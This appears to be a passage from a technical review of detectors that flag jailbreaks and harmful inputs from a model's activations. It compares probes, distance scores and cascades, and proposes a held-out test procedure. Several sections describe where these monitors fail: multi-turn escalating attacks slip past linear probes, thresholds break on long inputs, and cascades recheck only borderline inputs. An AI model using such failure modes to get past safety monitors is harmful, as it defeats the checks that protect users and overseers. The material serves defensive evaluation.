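The choice of token matters most. The trained network raises AUROC by only 0.016 to 0.036 over the full activation, though by 0.08 to 0.14 on InternVL3. With half of its training loss removed, the network does worse than the full activation. An auditor with little data could therefore start with the neighbour score on the full activation and add a trained network only if it helps on held-out sources.

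Every training dataset in this study contains only harmful or only harmless inputs, so grouping by dataset also teaches the network to recognise sources. Fomin found that ordinary probes use the same shortcut. The good results on new sources suggest that the network learned more than how to recognise sources. Separate results for XSTest, which contains both harmful and harmless inputs, would be stronger evidence, but the main comparison pools all the test sets.

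### The evidence against harmless-only detectors

Hua and colleagues argue that detectors fitted only to harmless data misclassify any change in the data as an attack. Their evidence comes from JailDAM, an earlier detector that uses an autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. JailDAM is trained on harmless inputs and flags any new input it reconstructs poorly.

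When the harmless test inputs came from the same collection as the training data, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.913. The AUROC fell to 0.706 when Hua and colleagues added two kinds of harmless input, everyday text instructions and medical images with questions. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so on average JailDAM scored the medical questions as slightly more suspicious than the attacks. The share of flags that were correct fell from 95% to 57%, partly because harmless inputs made up a larger share of the test.

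This result is only indirect evidence against harmless-only Mahalanobis distance, because JailDAM uses reconstruction error on vectors from a separate image-and-text model, not the protected model's activations. Hua and colleagues tested a harmless-only Mahalanobis distance on LLaVA's activations and got an AUROC of 0.994, but their harmless test inputs came from the collection used for fitting, so the test could not show whether the distance fails on unfamiliar harmless inputs. The Swahili result in MOOD is more direct evidence because it comes from Mahalanobis distance on a language model's activations, although the distance was part of a combined score.

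Hua and colleagues also gave JailDAM a second autoencoder, trained on harmful inputs, and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors. This raised the AUROC on their main test from 0.789 to 0.915. Most of the improvement came from catching more attacks. The true-positive rate rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, but the detector still wrongly flagged 24.4% of new harmless inputs, down from 27.1%.

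### Attacks spread over several turns

A multi-turn attack starts with requests that seem harmless and becomes harmful step by step. Both versions of RCS failed to detect these attacks when the training data contained none. R illustrates this weakness, in which a two-class rule misses a new attack that lies closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones.

Adding 5 to 10 multi-turn attacks to the training data greatly improved detection, while performance on the original test sets held up. In the neighbour version, the improvement must come from retraining the network that reduces the activations, unless the experiment used fewer than 50 neighbours. The score uses the 50th-nearest harmful example, and ten new examples can supply at most ten of those 50 neighbours, too few to explain the improvement by themselves.

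The added examples came from the same dataset as the 100 test attacks, so the result shows quick adaptation to one known collection. The detector may also have learned to flag any escalating or multi-turn conversation. It would still do well if it had, because the harmless test sets consist of single prompts and questions about images. Testing it on harmless multi-turn conversations about sensitive topics would show whether it flags those too.

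### Linear probes under longer and multi-turn inputs

The cyber-misuse probes for Gemini show how much this second test can matter. Kramár and colleagues kept long prompts and jailbreaks out of training and chose thresholds using only short inputs. The training data included multi-turn conversations, but the harmless ones were single-turn conversations joined together. The table compares two linear probes with the more complex probe the researchers selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the input. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest.

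| Test | Linear probe, average over tokens | Linear probe, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

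On short attacks, the two linear probes differ by little more than two percentage points. On multi-turn conversations, one misses most attacks and the other flags most harmless conversations. The false alarms probably occur because the highest of many moving averages tends to rise with input length, even when the input is harmless. A threshold chosen on short inputs is then too low for long ones.

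The selected probe handled long prompts well, missing 3.0% of attacks and flagging 1.2% of harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe directly on long prompts, which had a similar overall error but cost 22 times as much to train. For this shift, better pooling was an adequate substitute for more varied data. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks.

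They also combined probes with a language model in a cascade. The probe passes inputs with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. But a cascade like this rechecks only inputs near the probe's boundary. R's LDA score of −24 is far from the boundary, so R would pass without a second check.

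### Linear probes moved to another dataset

A probe can also lose accuracy when input length and the definition of harm stay the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fitted linear probes to predict whether the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 would call a model's reply to a prompt unsafe. They used 1,000 prompts each from BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Llama Guard 3 labelled both datasets, so a difference in labelling rules cannot explain any loss of accuracy.

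Probes fitted and tested on the same dataset had an average AUROC across six models of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on ToxicChat. When probes were fitted on one dataset and tested on the other, the average fell to 0.783. When the anchored probes described below were moved to another model, their detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 10% also fell more than their AUROC.

The study mainly aimed to reuse a probe on a different model. Two independently trained models do not share coordinates, even if their activations have the same number of dimensions. Standard probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than guessing. Bakker and Louizos therefore describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. For the safety task, they use 600 anchors and join the activations from all layers before measuring the angles. Each input is then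 represented by 600 angles in the same order for every model, so a linear probe on those angles can move between models.

| What changes between fitting and testing | Standard probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| Nothing, ToxicChat | 0.886 | 0.875 |
| Dataset only, average of both directions | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| Dataset and model, BeaverTails to ToxicChat | – | 0.651 |
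| Dataset and model, ToxicChat to BeaverTails | – | 0.796 |

Anchors, which are stored examples, let a probe be used across models, but they do not protect it from a change of dataset. Transfer was weaker from BeaverTails to ToxicChat than in the other direction, and the new inputs also lay farther from their nearest anchor. This suggests that distance to the nearest anchor could warn an auditor that a probe is working outside its range. The evidence comes from only one pair of datasets, so the auditor would need to check whether the warning works on others.

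### A test procedure for unfamiliar inputs

These results suggest holding out four kinds of material, each with both harmful and harmless examples. Without both, a detector can pass the test by giving every new input the same label.

| Held out from fitting | Harmful test inputs | Harmless test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A type of harm | Requests for that harm | Legitimate requests on the same subject |
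| A type of attack | Harmful requests presented in that way | Harmless requests with the same format, length and number of turns |
| A harmless domain, such as medicine | Harmful requests set in that domain | Ordinary questions from that domain |
| A language | Harmful requests in that language | Harmless requests in that language |

The test then runs as follows:

1. Remove the held-out material from every step, including the choice of layer, any reduction of dimensions and the setting of the threshold. Remove close relatives too. If one kind of tool deception stays in the training data, a test on another kind says little about unfamiliar harms.
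2. Fit the boundary and set the threshold on familiar data, for example to flag 1% of familiar harmless inputs. Do not change the threshold afterwards.
3. Report the share of harmful inputs missed and the share of harmless inputs flagged for each held-out group, with the number of examples. Keep familiar test sets out of the average. In MOOD, including one familiar set raised the guard model's average from 31.3% to 38.8%.
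4. Repeat any training that starts from random weights, and report the spread. In RCS, a single lucky run could have suggested a false-positive rate of 1.7% instead of 10.1%.
5. Add 5, 10 and 20 examples of the held-out group to the fitting data and repeat the test, using examples from a different source for testing if possible. This shows how quickly the auditor could repair the boundary after discovering such a group.

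The auditor should also consider pairing a two-class score with the novelty check described earlier, each with its own threshold. A person or a stronger model would then review inputs that the novelty check flags, such as R. None of the studies above tests this exact arrangement. MOOD adds the two scores, and the Gemini cascade sends on only inputs with intermediate scores.

The error rates in MOOD allow a rough estimate of how many harmless requests a novelty check would send to review. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests, of which 2,000 are in a language missing from the fitting data. If the check flags 1% of familiar requests and 98.4% of those in the new language, it sends 980 familiar requests and 1,968 unfamiliar ones to review. If 20 examples of the new language reduce its rate to 7.6%, the number of unfamiliar requests sent to review falls to 152. Reviewing flagged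 requests takes time, but blocking them automatically would at first cut off nearly everyone who uses that language.

A harmful request can still pass both checks if it looks harmless and familiar, so the auditor should report the share of held-out harmful inputs that neither check flags.
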